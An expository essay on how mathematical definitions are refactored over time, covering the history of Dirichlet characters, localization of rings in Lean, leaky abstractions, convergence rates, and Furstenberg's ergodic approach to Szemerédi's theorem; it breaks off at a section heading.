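Mathematicians often rewrite a proof long after everyone has accepted the theorem. Avigad compares this to refactoring in large software projects, since a proof may rest on definitions that many people contributed over decades or centuries. He and Morris studied in detail the case of a theorem about prime numbers that Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved in 1837. Modern proofs of it rely on Dirichlet characters, and in *Mathematics and language* (2015), Avigad recalls their surprise at finding no such notion in Dirichlet's papers. *The concept of "character" in Dirichlet's theorem on primes* (Avigad and Morris, 2012) traces how characters entered later versions of the proof, a process that lasted until 1927.

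Dirichlet proved that if m and k have no common factor, the list m, m + k, m + 2k, ... contains infinitely many primes. With m = 3 and k = 5 the list is 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, ..., so infinitely many primes leave the remainder 3 when divided by 5. The condition is needed because the list 2, 6, 10, 14, ..., where m and k share the factor 2, contains only one prime.

### The four characters modulo 5

The remainders 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a group under multiplication modulo 5. A character χ of this group gives each remainder a nonzero complex number in such a way that χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). The powers of 2 leave the remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the value of χ(2) determines all the others. Since 2⁴ leaves the remainder 1, χ(2) must be a number whose fourth power is 1. There are four of these "roots of unity", namely 1, i, −1 and −i, and each gives one character:

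| Remainder of n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ₁(n) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| χ₂(n) | 1 | i | −i | −1 |
| χ₃(n) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| χ₄(n) | 1 | −i | i | −1 |

If 5 divides n, mathematicians set χ(n) = 0. Now consider the weighted sum

χ₁(n) + iχ₂(n) − χ₃(n) − iχ₄(n)

When n leaves the remainder 3, this sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. When n leaves the remainder 2, it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and it is 0 for every other remainder too, so the sum picks out the numbers that leave the remainder 3. The weights 1, i, −1 and −i are the reciprocals of the characters' values at 3, and the same method works for any other remainder in the group.

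### Where the proof uses characters

Dirichlet started from Euler's proof that there are infinitely many primes. For any s greater than 1,

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ⋯ = the product, over all primes q, of 1/(1 − 1/qˢ)

Each factor on the right equals 1 + 1/qˢ + 1/q²ˢ + ⋯. Multiplying all the factors out gives the term for each whole number exactly once, because each number is a product of primes in only one way. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and Euler found that

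log(1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ⋯) = (the sum of 1/qˢ over all primes) + (something bounded)

As s falls toward 1, the left side grows without limit, so the sum over the primes must too. This would be impossible if there were only finitely many primes.

To adapt this to primes that leave the remainder 3, one might replace the numerators by 1 for numbers with that remainder and 0 for all others. But Euler's multiplication works only if the numerator for ab is the product of the numerators for a and b. Here 3 has the numerator 1, while 3 × 3 = 9 leaves the remainder 4 and has the numerator 0. Characters do multiply correctly, so one can use them as numerators instead. Let L(s, χ) be the sum of χ(n)/nˢ over all n. Euler's argument gives

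log L(s, χ) = (the sum of χ(q)/qˢ over all primes) + (something bounded)

Combining the four equations with the weights above leaves only the primes we want:

log L(s, χ₁) + i log L(s, χ₂) − log L(s, χ₃) − i log L(s, χ₄) = 4 × (the sum of 1/qˢ over primes with remainder 3) + (something bounded)

As s falls toward 1, the first term grows without bound. The theorem follows if the other terms stay bounded, which they do if L(s, χ) approaches a nonzero limit for each of the other characters. Modulo 5, these limits are about 0.43 for χ₃ and 0.86 ± 0.20i for χ₂ and χ₄. The hardest part of the general proof is showing that the limit is never zero for characters like χ₃, whose values are all real. Dirichlet needed deep results about quadratic forms to prove it.

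### Dirichlet's notation

Dirichlet had no symbol for a character. For a prime modulus, he chose a number whose powers give every nonzero remainder, such as 2 modulo 5. He called the exponent that gives n the index of n and wrote it as γ. The index of 3 modulo 5 is 3, since 2³ = 8, which leaves remainder 3. Where we write χ(n), he wrote ω^γ, with ω a root of unity, so his readers had to remember that γ depends on n.

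Other moduli are worse. For k = 120 = 8 × 3 × 5, his expression takes the form

θ^α φ^β ω^γ ω′^γ′

The exponents α and β describe the remainder of n modulo 8, γ describes it modulo 3, and γ′ modulo 5. The four bases are roots of unity, and different choices give the 32 characters modulo 120. At n = 7 the expression equals θω′. To sum over all the characters, Dirichlet wrote each base as a power of a fixed root and summed over these four new exponents, which he also used as subscripts to tell the L-series apart. A reader following a calculation about infinite series also had to keep track of two sets of exponents, one describing a number and the other a character.

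### What later authors changed

Dirichlet made the first revision himself. In 1841 he extended the theorem to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. This time he gave his product of roots a name, Ωₙ, and listed four properties:

1. The value at a product is the product of the values.
2. The value depends only on the remainder of n.
3. The values of one character at all the remainders add up to 0, unless they are all 1.
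4. The values of all the characters at one n add up to 0, unless n leaves the remainder 1.

The weighted sum depends on the fourth property. A reader with this list could follow the later calculation without remembering how the roots fitted together, and the same four facts worked for both of Dirichlet's theorems.

Dedekind published Dirichlet's lectures in 1863 with an appendix on the theorem. He stated the product formula for any completely multiplicative numerators. Readers could therefore follow that step without knowing about roots of unity, and could apply the formula to other series. In the 1871 edition he added a footnote introducing the notation χ(n). *Character and object* highlights this footnote because Dedekind changed very little else in the appendix. In 1879 he met functions of the same kind in his theory of ideals and called them characters, extending a term of Gauss's.

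Three years later Heinrich Weber defined characters for every finite group in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. He proved that any function with the first property is one of the characters he had constructed. Because the members of the group no longer had to be remainders, facts about characters now applied to classes of ideals and of quadratic forms as well. Weber used characters to show that each form in a broad class takes infinitely many prime values, which Dirichlet had proved only in a special case.

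Leopold Kronecker, who had written his dissertation under Dirichlet, kept the explicit roots in his lectures but represented all the exponents for a character by a single label (k), writing Ω^(k)(n). A reader could use this label throughout the proof and expand it when there was something to compute. Avigad and Morris conclude that abstraction does not have to discard information about how to calculate.

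Dirichlet had shown that the primes in a progression never run out, but not how far one may have to go to find the next. Kronecker showed how to calculate, for any given number, a larger number by which another prime in the progression must appear. For this he needed to know how far the limits of the L-series are from zero, which Dirichlet's methods gave only for real characters.

Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin each published a new version of the proof in 1896. Hadamard numbered the characters ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, ... and used the numbers as subscripts for the L-series. This removed the exponents, but the proof pairs each complex character with its conjugate, and the arbitrary numbers don't show which characters are paired. The conjugate replaces i with −i, so χ₄ is the conjugate of χ₂. De la Vallée Poussin listed the properties of characters and sorted the characters by their values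 as well as by their roots. The next year he made the character part of the notation, writing Z(s, χ) for what is now L(s, χ). This notation showed which character a series depended on and let him state general facts about the series without numbering the characters.

Edmund Landau's 1909 textbook still built the characters out of roots of unity. But Landau promised to prove the four properties and told readers that they could then "quickly forget the rather complicated definition of these functions completely". This is information hiding, 63 years before Parnas's paper. Partway through the book, Landau also switched from numbering the L-series to writing them as L(s, χ), shortly before he needed to relate the series of different characters to one another. In his 1927 textbook, he defined characters by their properties and wrote sums over them with the ordinary summation sign.

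Treating characters as objects also makes their own properties easier to prove. Modulo 5, the values of the four characters at 2 add up to 1 + i − 1 − i = 0. Dirichlet proved such facts by adding up the powers of a root of unity. The modern proof uses the fact that multiplying every character by χ₂ only rearranges the list. If T is the sum of the values at 2, then multiplying it by χ₂(2) = i leaves it unchanged, so iT = T and T = 0. The same argument works for any group member at which some character has a value other than 1. The proof still needs a lemma showing that such a character exists, usually by constructing one from roots of unity.

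### Why mathematicians were slow to accept characters as objects

Most authors who used characters before 1927 avoided summing over them directly. Dirichlet and Dedekind summed over roots or exponents, and Hadamard summed over his arbitrary numbers. De la Vallée Poussin did sum over characters, but he used the sign S instead of the usual Σ, as Dirichlet had done in 1841. Several authors also wrote that a formula about an arbitrary character "represents" or "contains" many separate formulas, which nobody would say of a formula about an arbitrary number.

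One reason is that they had no general concept of a function that included characters. For most of the century, "function" meant a function of real or complex numbers. When Gotthold Eisenstein used the word for functions of whole numbers in 1850, he justified it by treating them as functions of real numbers that might have no meaning between the whole numbers. Avigad and Morris found nobody using the word for arbitrary domains before 1879, when Dedekind and the logician Gottlob Frege both did so.

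It was also unclear when two expressions stood for the same character. Modulo 5, for example, one can define indices using powers of 3 instead of 2. Then 3 has index 1, so choosing ω = i gives the value i at 3, which is χ₄ and not χ₂. Changing the base therefore changes the character if a character is an expression, but both bases produce the same four characters if a character is a table of values. Mathematicians now take the second view, so the definition of L(s, χ) must not depend on how χ is written. They had to settle such rules before they could safely use characters as arguments of other functions.

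Some mathematicians also thought a definition should tell them how to calculate. Kronecker did not reject definitions and proofs that failed to do this, but he considered them incomplete. *Character and object* treats such caution as reasonable, and Frege's experience supports that view. His logic let him treat functions through objects that stood for their values, and Bertrand Russell showed that this logic led to a contradiction.

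But characters are an unusually safe kind of function, because each can be written out as a finite table. The delay probably also reflects how seldom anyone rewrote the proof. Dedekind had the general notion by 1879 but did not use it to revise his old appendix, and for long stretches of the ninety years nobody was working on the interface.

### Lakatos and concepts that come from proofs

*Proofs and Refutations* (1976), by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, gives a general account of how concepts grow through revision. An imaginary class discusses Euler's rule that a solid with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cubical hollow sealed inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that fails rather than declare that the hollow cube isn't a proper polyhedron. The proof removes one face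 and stretches the remaining surface flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. "Solids that can be stretched flat in this way" then becomes a new concept, and the rule holds for those solids.

His main historical example comes from analysis. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy argued that a convergent series of continuous functions always has a continuous sum, although Joseph Fourier's work already contained counterexamples. Philipp Seidel examined the proof in 1847 and found its hidden assumption, which led to the concept of uniform convergence.

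The four properties of characters also came from examining a proof. Landau could tell readers to forget the construction because he had checked that the rest of the argument used only those properties. However, no counterexample forced anyone to look for them, since the theorem was true as stated. Dirichlet's successors wanted a proof that was easier to read and methods they could use elsewhere, so most of their changes were refactoring, although Kronecker's bound was a new result.

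This history suggests that a conceptual step can be divided. Seven authors contributed to the modern treatment, some of their changes were small, and there is no sign that the early ones had the final version in mind. They communicated mainly through print, so they did not need to work in the same place. Some of the work also looks easy to delegate. Someone could go through Dirichlet's proof and list the facts about the expression θ^α φ^β ω^γ ω′^γ′ that each step uses. The list for each step would be short, and somebody could test the combined list by rewriting the proof from it.

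The evidence is weaker for workers who see only fragments, because all seven authors understood the whole proof and had as much time as they wanted to think about it. Some of the revisions may also have come from single insights. Weber's general definition drew on Dedekind's characters of ideals and on the idea of an abstract group, so it needed someone who knew both and saw the connection between them.

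### Where Dirichlet's idea came from

The interface came after the theorem, so Dirichlet evidently didn't need it. His indispensable idea was to use roots of unity to separate the primes by remainder. He left no account of how he found it, but the appendix to *Character and object* reconstructs a likely route.

Anyone who knows the sum and the difference of two numbers can recover the first by adding them and halving the result. In 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange used the same trick with more unknowns while studying how to solve polynomial equations. For three unknowns t₀, t₁ and t₂, let ω be a complex cube root of 1. If one knows the three sums

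t₀ + t₁ + t₂

t₀ + ωt₁ + ω²t₂

t₀ + ω²t₁ + ωt₂

then adding them gives 3t₀, because 1 + ω + ω² = 0. Suitable weights isolate t₁ or t₂ instead.

Gauss applied the method in 1801 to the equation xᵖ = 1, where p is prime. He arranged the unknowns by their indices, so that the coefficient attached to mn was the product of those attached to m and n. Dirichlet knew this work well, and saw that Euler's product formula needed coefficients with this property and that Lagrange's trick would then separate the sums over primes.

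All the ingredients were therefore in print 36 years before Dirichlet's proof. Proving the theorem was also a known problem, because Adrien-Marie Legendre had assumed it without proof and Gauss had pointed out the gap. Gauss never proved it, although he had published the last ingredient, which suggests that combining them was hard even for someone who knew the material.

A mathematician may still have been able to ask for the missing idea. Anyone who tries Euler's argument on a single remainder finds that the numerators don't multiply correctly, and could then ask a colleague for functions that do multiply and can be combined to pick out one remainder. A specialist in Gauss's work might have answered quickly. As with Pólya's proof of Carleman's inequality, they can make the request precise only after a failed attempt, and they have to recognize that the failure is worth asking about.

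## Rings of fractions in Lean and what definitions fail to hide

Landau's readers could forget how he had built the characters and fill a small gap in a later step without noticing. Lean checks every step, so it exposes such gaps. Kevin Buzzard, Chris Hughes and colleagues found one in a standard textbook argument, as they recount in *Schemes in Lean* (2021). The formal version of a key lemma turned out to depend on how the rings in the argument were constructed, although mathematicians say that the construction doesn't matter.

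### Two ways to build the same ring

A ring is a system, such as the integers, with addition, subtraction and multiplication that obey the usual rules. Division isn't always possible in a ring. Localizing a ring means adding just enough fractions to allow division by chosen members.

Suppose we want to divide integers by 2 and 3. We can do this in one step by allowing powers of 6 as denominators. The resulting ring, written Z[1/6] (Z stands for the integers), contains 5/12, because 5/12 = 15/36, but it doesn't contain 1/5. We can also do it in two steps. First we form Z[1/2], whose denominators are powers of 2. Then we take fractions with numerators from Z[1/2] and powers of 3 as denominators. In this ring, Z[1/2][1/3], the number 5/12 appears as (5/4)/3.

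The general construction starts from a ring R and a set S of denominators, which must contain 1 and the product of any two of its members. A fraction r/s comes from a pair (r, s), and two pairs (r₁, s₁) and (r₂, s₂) give the same fraction if r₁s₂t = r₂s₁t for some t in S. With integers and nonzero denominators we can cancel the t, but we need it in rings where two nonzero members can have the product 0. For example, 3 × 2 = 0 modulo 6, so if we give 2 an inverse, then 3 = 3 × 2 × ½ = 0. Taking t = 2 in the rule gives 3/1 = 0/1, as required.

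Strictly speaking, then, the fraction 5/12 is a set of pairs. In Z[1/6] the set contains (15, 36), while in Z[1/2][1/3] it contains (5/4, 3), whose first entry is itself a set of pairs. The two rings therefore have different members, although mathematicians would call them the same ring.

### The universal property

A universal property describes an object by its maps to or from other objects. A map between rings here means a function that preserves addition, multiplication and the number 1. A localization of R at S is a ring L, with a map from R to L, such that:

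- Every member of S has an inverse in L.
- If A is any other ring with a map from R that gives every member of S an inverse, then exactly one map from L to A agrees with it on R.

If R is the integers and we want to invert 2 and 3, A can be any ring in which 2 and 3 have inverses. The integers modulo 5 qualify, because 2 × 3 = 6 leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 5. The fraction 7/12 can only go to 1, because 7 and 12 both leave the remainder 2, and 2/2 = 1.

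Any two rings with this property are isomorphic, which means that their members match one for one in a way that preserves addition and multiplication. Suppose that L and M both have the property. Since S has inverses in M, the property of L gives a map from L to M, and in the same way the property of M gives a map back. Going from L to M and back is a map from L to itself that agrees with the map from R. Leaving every member of L where it is also gives such a map. The property allows only one, so the round trip changes nothing. The same is true starting from M, so the two maps undo each other. This isomorphism is the only one that agrees on R, because the property allows only one such map from L to M. In the example, it sends 15/36 to (5/4)/3.

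Some descriptions are weaker. Buzzard's *Grothendieck's use of equality* (2024) gives the example of groups with five members. Any two are isomorphic, but in more than one way, because sending each member to its square is an isomorphism from such a group to itself. Calling two of these groups "the same" therefore doesn't settle which member of one matches which member of the other.

### Benacerraf's two kinds of numbers

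Even whole numbers have several constructions. Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Both learn that the number 1 is {∅}, the set whose only member is the empty set. For Ernie, the number after x contains x and all the members of x. For Johnny, it contains only x:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie | {∅} | {∅, {∅}} | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} |
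| Johnny | {∅} | {{∅}} | {{{∅}}} |

Ernie and Johnny agree about arithmetic and about how many marbles are in a bag, but Ernie can prove that 3 is a member of 17, and Johnny can prove that it isn't. People who have used numbers all their lives can't settle the disagreement. Benacerraf argued that if 3 were a particular set, there would have to be a reason to prefer that set to its rivals. Since there is none, he concluded that numbers are not sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* treats his paper as central to the start of the modern debate about structuralism, roughly the view that mathematics is about structures rather than particular objects.

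Whether 3 belongs to 17 depends on the construction behind the numbers' interface. The question can't be stated in Lean because numbers and sets have different types, but a lemma can still depend on a construction in less obvious ways.

### The lemma that did not fit

Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, ran Thursday evening meetings where undergraduates learned to use Lean. In late 2017 the group set out to define schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, introduced by Alexander Grothendieck in the 1960s. A scheme is made of pieces glued together, each of which comes from a ring and its localizations. Kenny Lau, a first-year student, constructed localizations as fractions and proved that they have the universal property. Hughes, also in his first year, then proved a lemma about how the localizations of a ring fit together.

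For the integers and the denominators 2 and 3, the lemma implies that if a number equals both a/2ᵐ and b/3ⁿ, with a and b integers, it is an integer. Then 3ⁿa = 2ᵐb, so 2ᵐ divides 3ⁿa. Since 2ᵐ and 3ⁿ have no common factor, 2ᵐ must divide a.

The general lemma covers any ring R with elements f₁, f₂, ..., fₙ that have multiples adding up to 1, as 3 and 2 do in the integers because 3 − 2 = 1. If we pick one element from each ring R[1/fᵢ], and the elements picked from R[1/fᵢ] and R[1/fⱼ] agree in R[1/fᵢfⱼ] for every i and j, then exactly one element of R maps to all of them.

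To prove that every ring gives a scheme, Buzzard had to apply the lemma to a localization, R[1/f]. This gave him a statement about rings made in two steps, such as R[1/f][1/g], but he needed one about rings made in one step, such as R[1/fg]. These rings are isomorphic, as Z[1/2][1/3] and Z[1/6] are, but Lean has no general rule for replacing a ring with an isomorphic one, so he could not use the result as it stood.

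The Stacks project, the online reference the group was following, covers this step in one line, but Buzzard and colleagues needed several hundred lines of Lean. They had an isomorphism between each two-step ring and its one-step counterpart, but they also had to prove that the maps between the rings matched. They expected this to follow from the universal property, but one of the maps in the lemma subtracts one ring element from another. Subtraction doesn't preserve multiplication, so the property doesn't cover that map. They had to handle the two terms of the subtraction separately, and most of the resulting lemmas were useless for anything else.

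### Strickland's characterization

Buzzard eventually saw that Hughes had set out to prove the wrong lemma. It should have been about any localization, not only the ones Lau had constructed. In 2018 another undergraduate, Amelia Livingston, wrote a new theory that covered them all, and Ramon Fernández Mir, a master's student, then rebuilt the definition of schemes on top of it. Now one only had to check that R[1/f][1/g] is a localization of R at the powers of fg, which is easy. The change removed hundreds of lines of code.

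The group still had to choose what "any localization" should mean in Lean. The universal property was the obvious candidate, but the mathematician Neil Strickland suggested another. By his definition, a ring L with a map from R is a localization at S if it meets three conditions:

1. Every member of S has an inverse in L.
2. Every member of L is a fraction r/s, with r from R and s from S.
3. A member r of R becomes 0 in L exactly when rs = 0 for some s in S.

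This is enough to tell when two fractions are equal. In L, r₁/s₁ = r₂/s₂ exactly when r₁s₂ − r₂s₁ maps to 0, which by the third condition means that (r₁s₂ − r₂s₁)t = 0 for some t in S. This is the same rule as in the original construction, so people can calculate with fractions without knowing how they were constructed.

It is surprisingly hard to tell from the universal property which members of R become 0 in L. If rs = 0 for some s in S, multiplying by the inverse of s gives r = 0 in L. The converse is harder. Suppose that no s in S gives rs = 0. To show that r is not 0 in L, we need a ring A in which the members of S have inverses and r is not 0. Since L maps to A, r can't be 0 in L either. If R is the integers, A can be the rational numbers. For a general ring, the textbook choice of A is the ring of fractions itself, so the proof has to use the construction that the property was supposed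 to hide. Buzzard learned of this example from the mathematician Patrick Massot.

Buzzard's group expected adapting Hughes's proof to be hard, but it was very easy because the proof had used only the three facts on Strickland's list. Someone who knew nothing about schemes could therefore have found the list by noting what each step of the proof used, as one could have done with Dirichlet's characters. But nobody had a reason to ask for the list until Buzzard had finished a first version and seen what was wrong with that version.

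Buzzard calls Strickland's characterization "in some sense new mathematics" because it isn't in the argument on paper, although it is not hard to prove it equivalent to the universal property. He expects formalizing harder parts of algebraic geometry to require more such inventions. This one was small, and several people shared the work around it. The definition of schemes that entered Mathlib took a different route and no longer needs Hughes's lemma at this step, but Livingston's theory became the library's foundation for localization.

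### Buzzard's three assertions about equality

Buzzard examines three beliefs mathematicians hold about objects that a property determines up to unique isomorphism. One is that they can develop the object's whole theory from the property, without looking at any construction. He calls this false because of Massot's example. His verdict seems too strong, since he also suspects that the universal property was a poor choice, and Strickland's characterization did let the group avoid the construction.

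Mathematicians also treat any two objects with the property as equal, on the grounds that every meaningful statement about one holds for the other. Buzzard considers this dangerous because an equals sign makes it easy to forget to check that an argument doesn't rely on the details of one construction.

The remaining belief is that objects can be treated as equal whenever they are "canonically" isomorphic. Buzzard calls this meaningless because nobody has defined the word. The first volume of Grothendieck's treatise on schemes uses it hundreds of times without a definition. By Grothendieck's convention, Z[1/6] = Z[1/12], since being able to divide by 12 also allows division by 2 and 3. Buzzard's group avoided choosing between 6 and 12 by using every possible denominator at once, as the mathematician Reid Barton had suggested. In this case, the denominators are all products of 2s and 3s and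 their negatives.

Mathematicians sometimes call a map "canonical" even though it involves a real choice. A central theorem of class field theory, a branch of number theory, gives a canonical isomorphism between two groups. Composing it with the map that sends each element to its inverse gives another isomorphism, and number theorists use both, depending on which leaves fewer minus signs in their results. Anyone who combines two papers has to find out which isomorphism each paper uses, and the theorem's statement may not make this clear. Buzzard doesn't think these habits have led to false results in algebraic geometry, and he grants that they make the subject easier to think about.

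### Leaky abstractions

The programmer Joel Spolsky generalized from such problems in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002): "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

One of his examples is SQL, a language for searching databases. The user describes the records they want, and the database system works out how to find them. Suppose the user asks for all records in which a = b and b = c. Adding "and a = c" can't change the result, but on some systems it makes the search much faster. To find out why a search is slow, the user has to study the procedure that SQL was designed to hide. Both searches return the same records, so this is compatible with Reynolds's theorem, which guarantees results but not speed.

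Spolsky concluded that abstractions save time working but not time learning, because people who know only the interface get stuck when it leaks. He wrote that one leak could take two weeks to sort out. A node in an HCH tree could get stuck if it had neither the background nor the two weeks. But Spolsky argued from a handful of examples, and the words "to some degree" make his law almost impossible to refute. How often an interface leaks matters more for dividing work, and he gave no figures for that.

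### Limits and lost rates

A mathematical definition can leak by hiding a quantity that somebody later needs. A sequence converges to a limit a if, for every ε > 0, there is an N such that all terms from the Nth onward are within ε of a. This definition hides the witness N, as the definition of "divides" hides a witness. A rate of convergence is a rule that gives a suitable N for each ε.

Both of these expressions converge to π as one adds more terms:

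4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ⋯)

16(1/5 − 1/(3 × 5³) + 1/(5 × 5⁵) − ⋯) − 4(1/239 − 1/(3 × 239³) + ⋯)

A theorem that uses only the limit applies to both expressions. But calculating π to within one ten-billionth takes about ten billion terms of the first expression and only nine of the second, seven from its first bracket and two from its second.

Unlike the witness for divisibility, a rate of convergence may be impossible to recover. *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities* (2022) notes that a computer can generate a sequence that converges to 0 even though no program can compute its rate. To build one, number all computer programs that run without input. Let the nth term be 1/k, where k is the lowest number among the first n programs that stop at exactly their nth step, or 0 if none of them does. Each program stops at most once, so at most k terms are at least 1/k, and the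 sequence converges to 0. If we could compute a rate, we could compute for each program a step by which it must stop if it ever stops. We could then run the program to that step to find out whether it ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all programs.

Logicians have a partial substitute, which the mathematician Terence Tao named metastability. They look for a long stretch over which a sequence changes very little, rather than the point at which it settles down for good. Suppose a sequence never decreases and stays between 0 and 1, and we want a stretch of a million steps over which it rises by less than 1/10. We can divide its first eleven million steps into eleven equal stretches. If the sequence rose by at least 1/10 in each, it would rise by at least 1.1 in total, which is impossible. So at least one of the eleven stretches works, even if the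 sequence has no computable rate of convergence, but we don't learn whether the sequence rises again afterward.

*On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem* (2020) uses bounds of this kind for a result in probability theory that has no computable rate. *Logical Metatheorems for Abstract Spaces axiomatized in Positive Bounded Logic II* (2026) proves that one can extract such bounds from large classes of proofs. The bounds come from the proof that a sequence converges, which a user of the theorem would normally ignore. Kronecker likewise went back to Dirichlet's proof to find how far away the next prime could be.

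### Writing the specification first

One way to keep a lemma from depending on a construction is to write the lemma before the construction exists. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe how they did this in the liquid tensor experiment. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists used Lean to check a difficult theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, finishing in July 2022. Scholze had said that while looking for the proof, he couldn't keep all the objects in his head at once.

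The theorem is about Ext groups, which algebraists use to measure how objects can combine. The team first stated only what kind of input Ext takes and what kind of output it gives, with the word "sorry" in place of the construction. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for anything, including a proof. They then stated the main properties Ext should have, with "sorry" in place of each proof. People could start using these properties at once while others worked on the construction, and nobody could rely on its details because they hadn't been written yet.

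The team had to change Ext to accept more general inputs. Proofs that used only its stated properties should still work after such a change, and Lean reported errors in the proofs that no longer worked.

According to Commelin and Topaz, contributors did not need to remember or even understand the whole project to work on one piece. That is close to what factored cognition requires. But the contributors were specialists who could take as long as they liked, and they started from a theorem that already had a proof on paper.

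One risk of the method is that if a property with a placeholder turns out to be false, people may have to redo everything they built on it. Another is that a finished definition may not mean what its name suggests. The main theorem says that certain Ext groups are zero, so it would have been trivially true if somebody had defined all Ext groups as zero. The theorem depends on several thousand definitions, too many for a reader to check, so the team proved test facts, such as that a particular Ext group has the structure mathematicians expect. Commelin and Topaz compare this to deciding that something is a duck because it looks, swims and quacks like one. They also conceded that Lean was hard to learn and that formal proofs were still too different from ordinary mathematical writing.

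Writing a specification first might not have helped Hughes. The obvious specification for a localization in 2017 was the universal property, which doesn't directly state which elements of the ring become 0, and his proof relied on that information.

### Univalence

A more radical remedy is to change the foundations of mathematics so that isomorphic structures count as equal. Homotopy type theory does this with Vladimir Voevodsky's univalence axiom. For structures such as rings, the axiom implies, roughly, that the ways two of them can be equal correspond exactly to the isomorphisms between them. Z[1/6] and Z[1/2][1/3] are then equal, so anything proved about one also holds for the other.

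The axiom makes equality more complicated. With it, a set with two members is equal to itself in two ways, one that leaves the members in place and one that swaps them. Lean can't include the axiom, because in Lean any two proofs of the same equality are equal.

Buzzard and colleagues argued that univalence would not have solved their problem. It would have let them replace each ring in the lemma with an equal one, but they would still have had to show that the maps between the rings matched, which was most of the work. Zeuner and Mörtberg (2022), in *A Univalent Formalization of Constructive Affine Schemes*, avoided this step in Cubical Agda, a proof assistant in which univalence holds. They treated each localization as a ring together with its map from R. Between two such localizations there is at most one map that agrees on R, so any two candidates are the same and don't need to be compared.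 The Lean group had eventually used the same fact, but had to apply it to each map by hand.

This approach still took effort. Many denominators can describe the same piece of a scheme, so Zeuner and Mörtberg had to show that the equalities between the different choices fit together. For example, going from Z[1/6] to Z[1/12] and then to Z[1/18] must give the same result as going from Z[1/6] to Z[1/18] directly. They also used explicit fractions to prove their version of Hughes's lemma because that was simpler.

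Eckl (2026), in *Grothendieck's Equality vs Voevodsky's Equality*, gives another example of work that univalence doesn't remove. Defining the whole numbers by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 1 is good for proving the laws of arithmetic, but binary notation is much better for calculating. The two systems are equal as sets in many ways, but using the laws for binary calculations requires the one equality that preserves addition and multiplication. Someone has to prove that it does, with or without univalence.

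Eckl also gives a general recipe for finding characterizations like Strickland's. One lists the operations that build the members of an object, then states that they produce every member and specifies when two results are equal. For localization, the main operation is forming the fraction r/s. The recipe makes the search look fairly routine once a construction exists, but it is still unclear how well it would work for someone who didn't already know the answer, because Eckl developed it several years after Strickland's suggestion and used localization as an example.

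## Szemerédi's theorem and proofs that cross fields

Buzzard's group needed a better description of an object they already had. Other problems need an idea from a different field, and these are harder to delegate. Someone who splits up a problem about whole numbers will naturally send the parts to people who study whole numbers. If the solution lies in another field, they may all do their parts well and still miss it. Two famous results drew on another field. Hillel Furstenberg found a new proof of a theorem about whole numbers in 1977, and an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry in May 2026.

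### Progressions in dense sets

An arithmetic progression is a list of equally spaced numbers, such as 4, 7, 10, 13. The density of a set E of whole numbers up to N is the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to E. The upper density of E is the largest value that this share keeps coming arbitrarily close to as N grows. The multiples of 7 have upper density 1/7, and the square numbers have upper density 0.

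In 1975 Endre Szemerédi proved a conjecture of Paul Erdős and Pál Turán that every set of positive integers with positive upper density contains arithmetic progressions of every finite length. In the equivalent finite version, for any δ above 0 and any length k, there is a number N(δ, k) such that for every N larger than N(δ, k), any set of at least δN of the numbers from 1 to N contains a progression of k terms.

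Szemerédi's proof was elementary but very hard to follow. As Terence Tao recounts in *What is good mathematics?*, Furstenberg then noticed an analogy with ergodic theory, which studies how moving systems behave in the long run, including whether they return close to an earlier state.

### Turning a set of numbers into a moving system

A measure-preserving system is a space X in which regions have a size, called their measure, together with a rule T that moves the points around without changing the measure of any region. The whole space has measure 1. For a region A, let Aₙ be the set of points that will be in A after n moves. Kra, in *Ergodic methods in additive combinatorics*, gives the translation in about a page:

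1. Write E as an endless row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in place n if n belongs to E. Call this row a.
2. Let X be the collection of all such rows, and let T slide a row one place to the left.
3. Let A be the set of rows that have a 1 in place 0. Sliding a by n places brings its nth entry to place 0, so the result is in A exactly when n is in E.
4. Define the measure of a region as the long-run share of slides that put a in that region. The measure of A is then the density of E. These shares may never settle down, so one counts only up to selected values of N, chosen so that the shares do settle. T preserves the measure because one extra slide affects only the two ends of the count.
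5. Suppose that for some n, the regions A, Aₙ and A₂ₙ overlap in a region of positive measure. Then some slide of m places puts a in all three, so m, m + n and m + 2n belong to E.

The overlap follows from Furstenberg's recurrence theorem, which states that in any measure-preserving system, for any region A of positive measure and any k, there is an n for which A, Aₙ, A₂ₙ, ..., Aₖₙ overlap with positive measure.

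Suppose E contains the integers that leave remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 5. Sliding the row a by five places leaves it unchanged, so only five rows matter. Each has measure 1/5, and T moves them in a cycle. Every point of A returns after 5, 10 and 15 moves, which gives progressions such as 1, 6, 11, 16. If we instead toss a coin for each integer to decide whether it belongs to E, then A, Aₙ and A₂ₙ are independent regions of measure 1/2, and their overlap has measure 1/8 for every n.

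Furstenberg proved that every system is, roughly, a stack of layers that behave like the circle, with a top layer that behaves like the coin tosses. He could then prove recurrence one layer at a time.

### Recurrence with two terms

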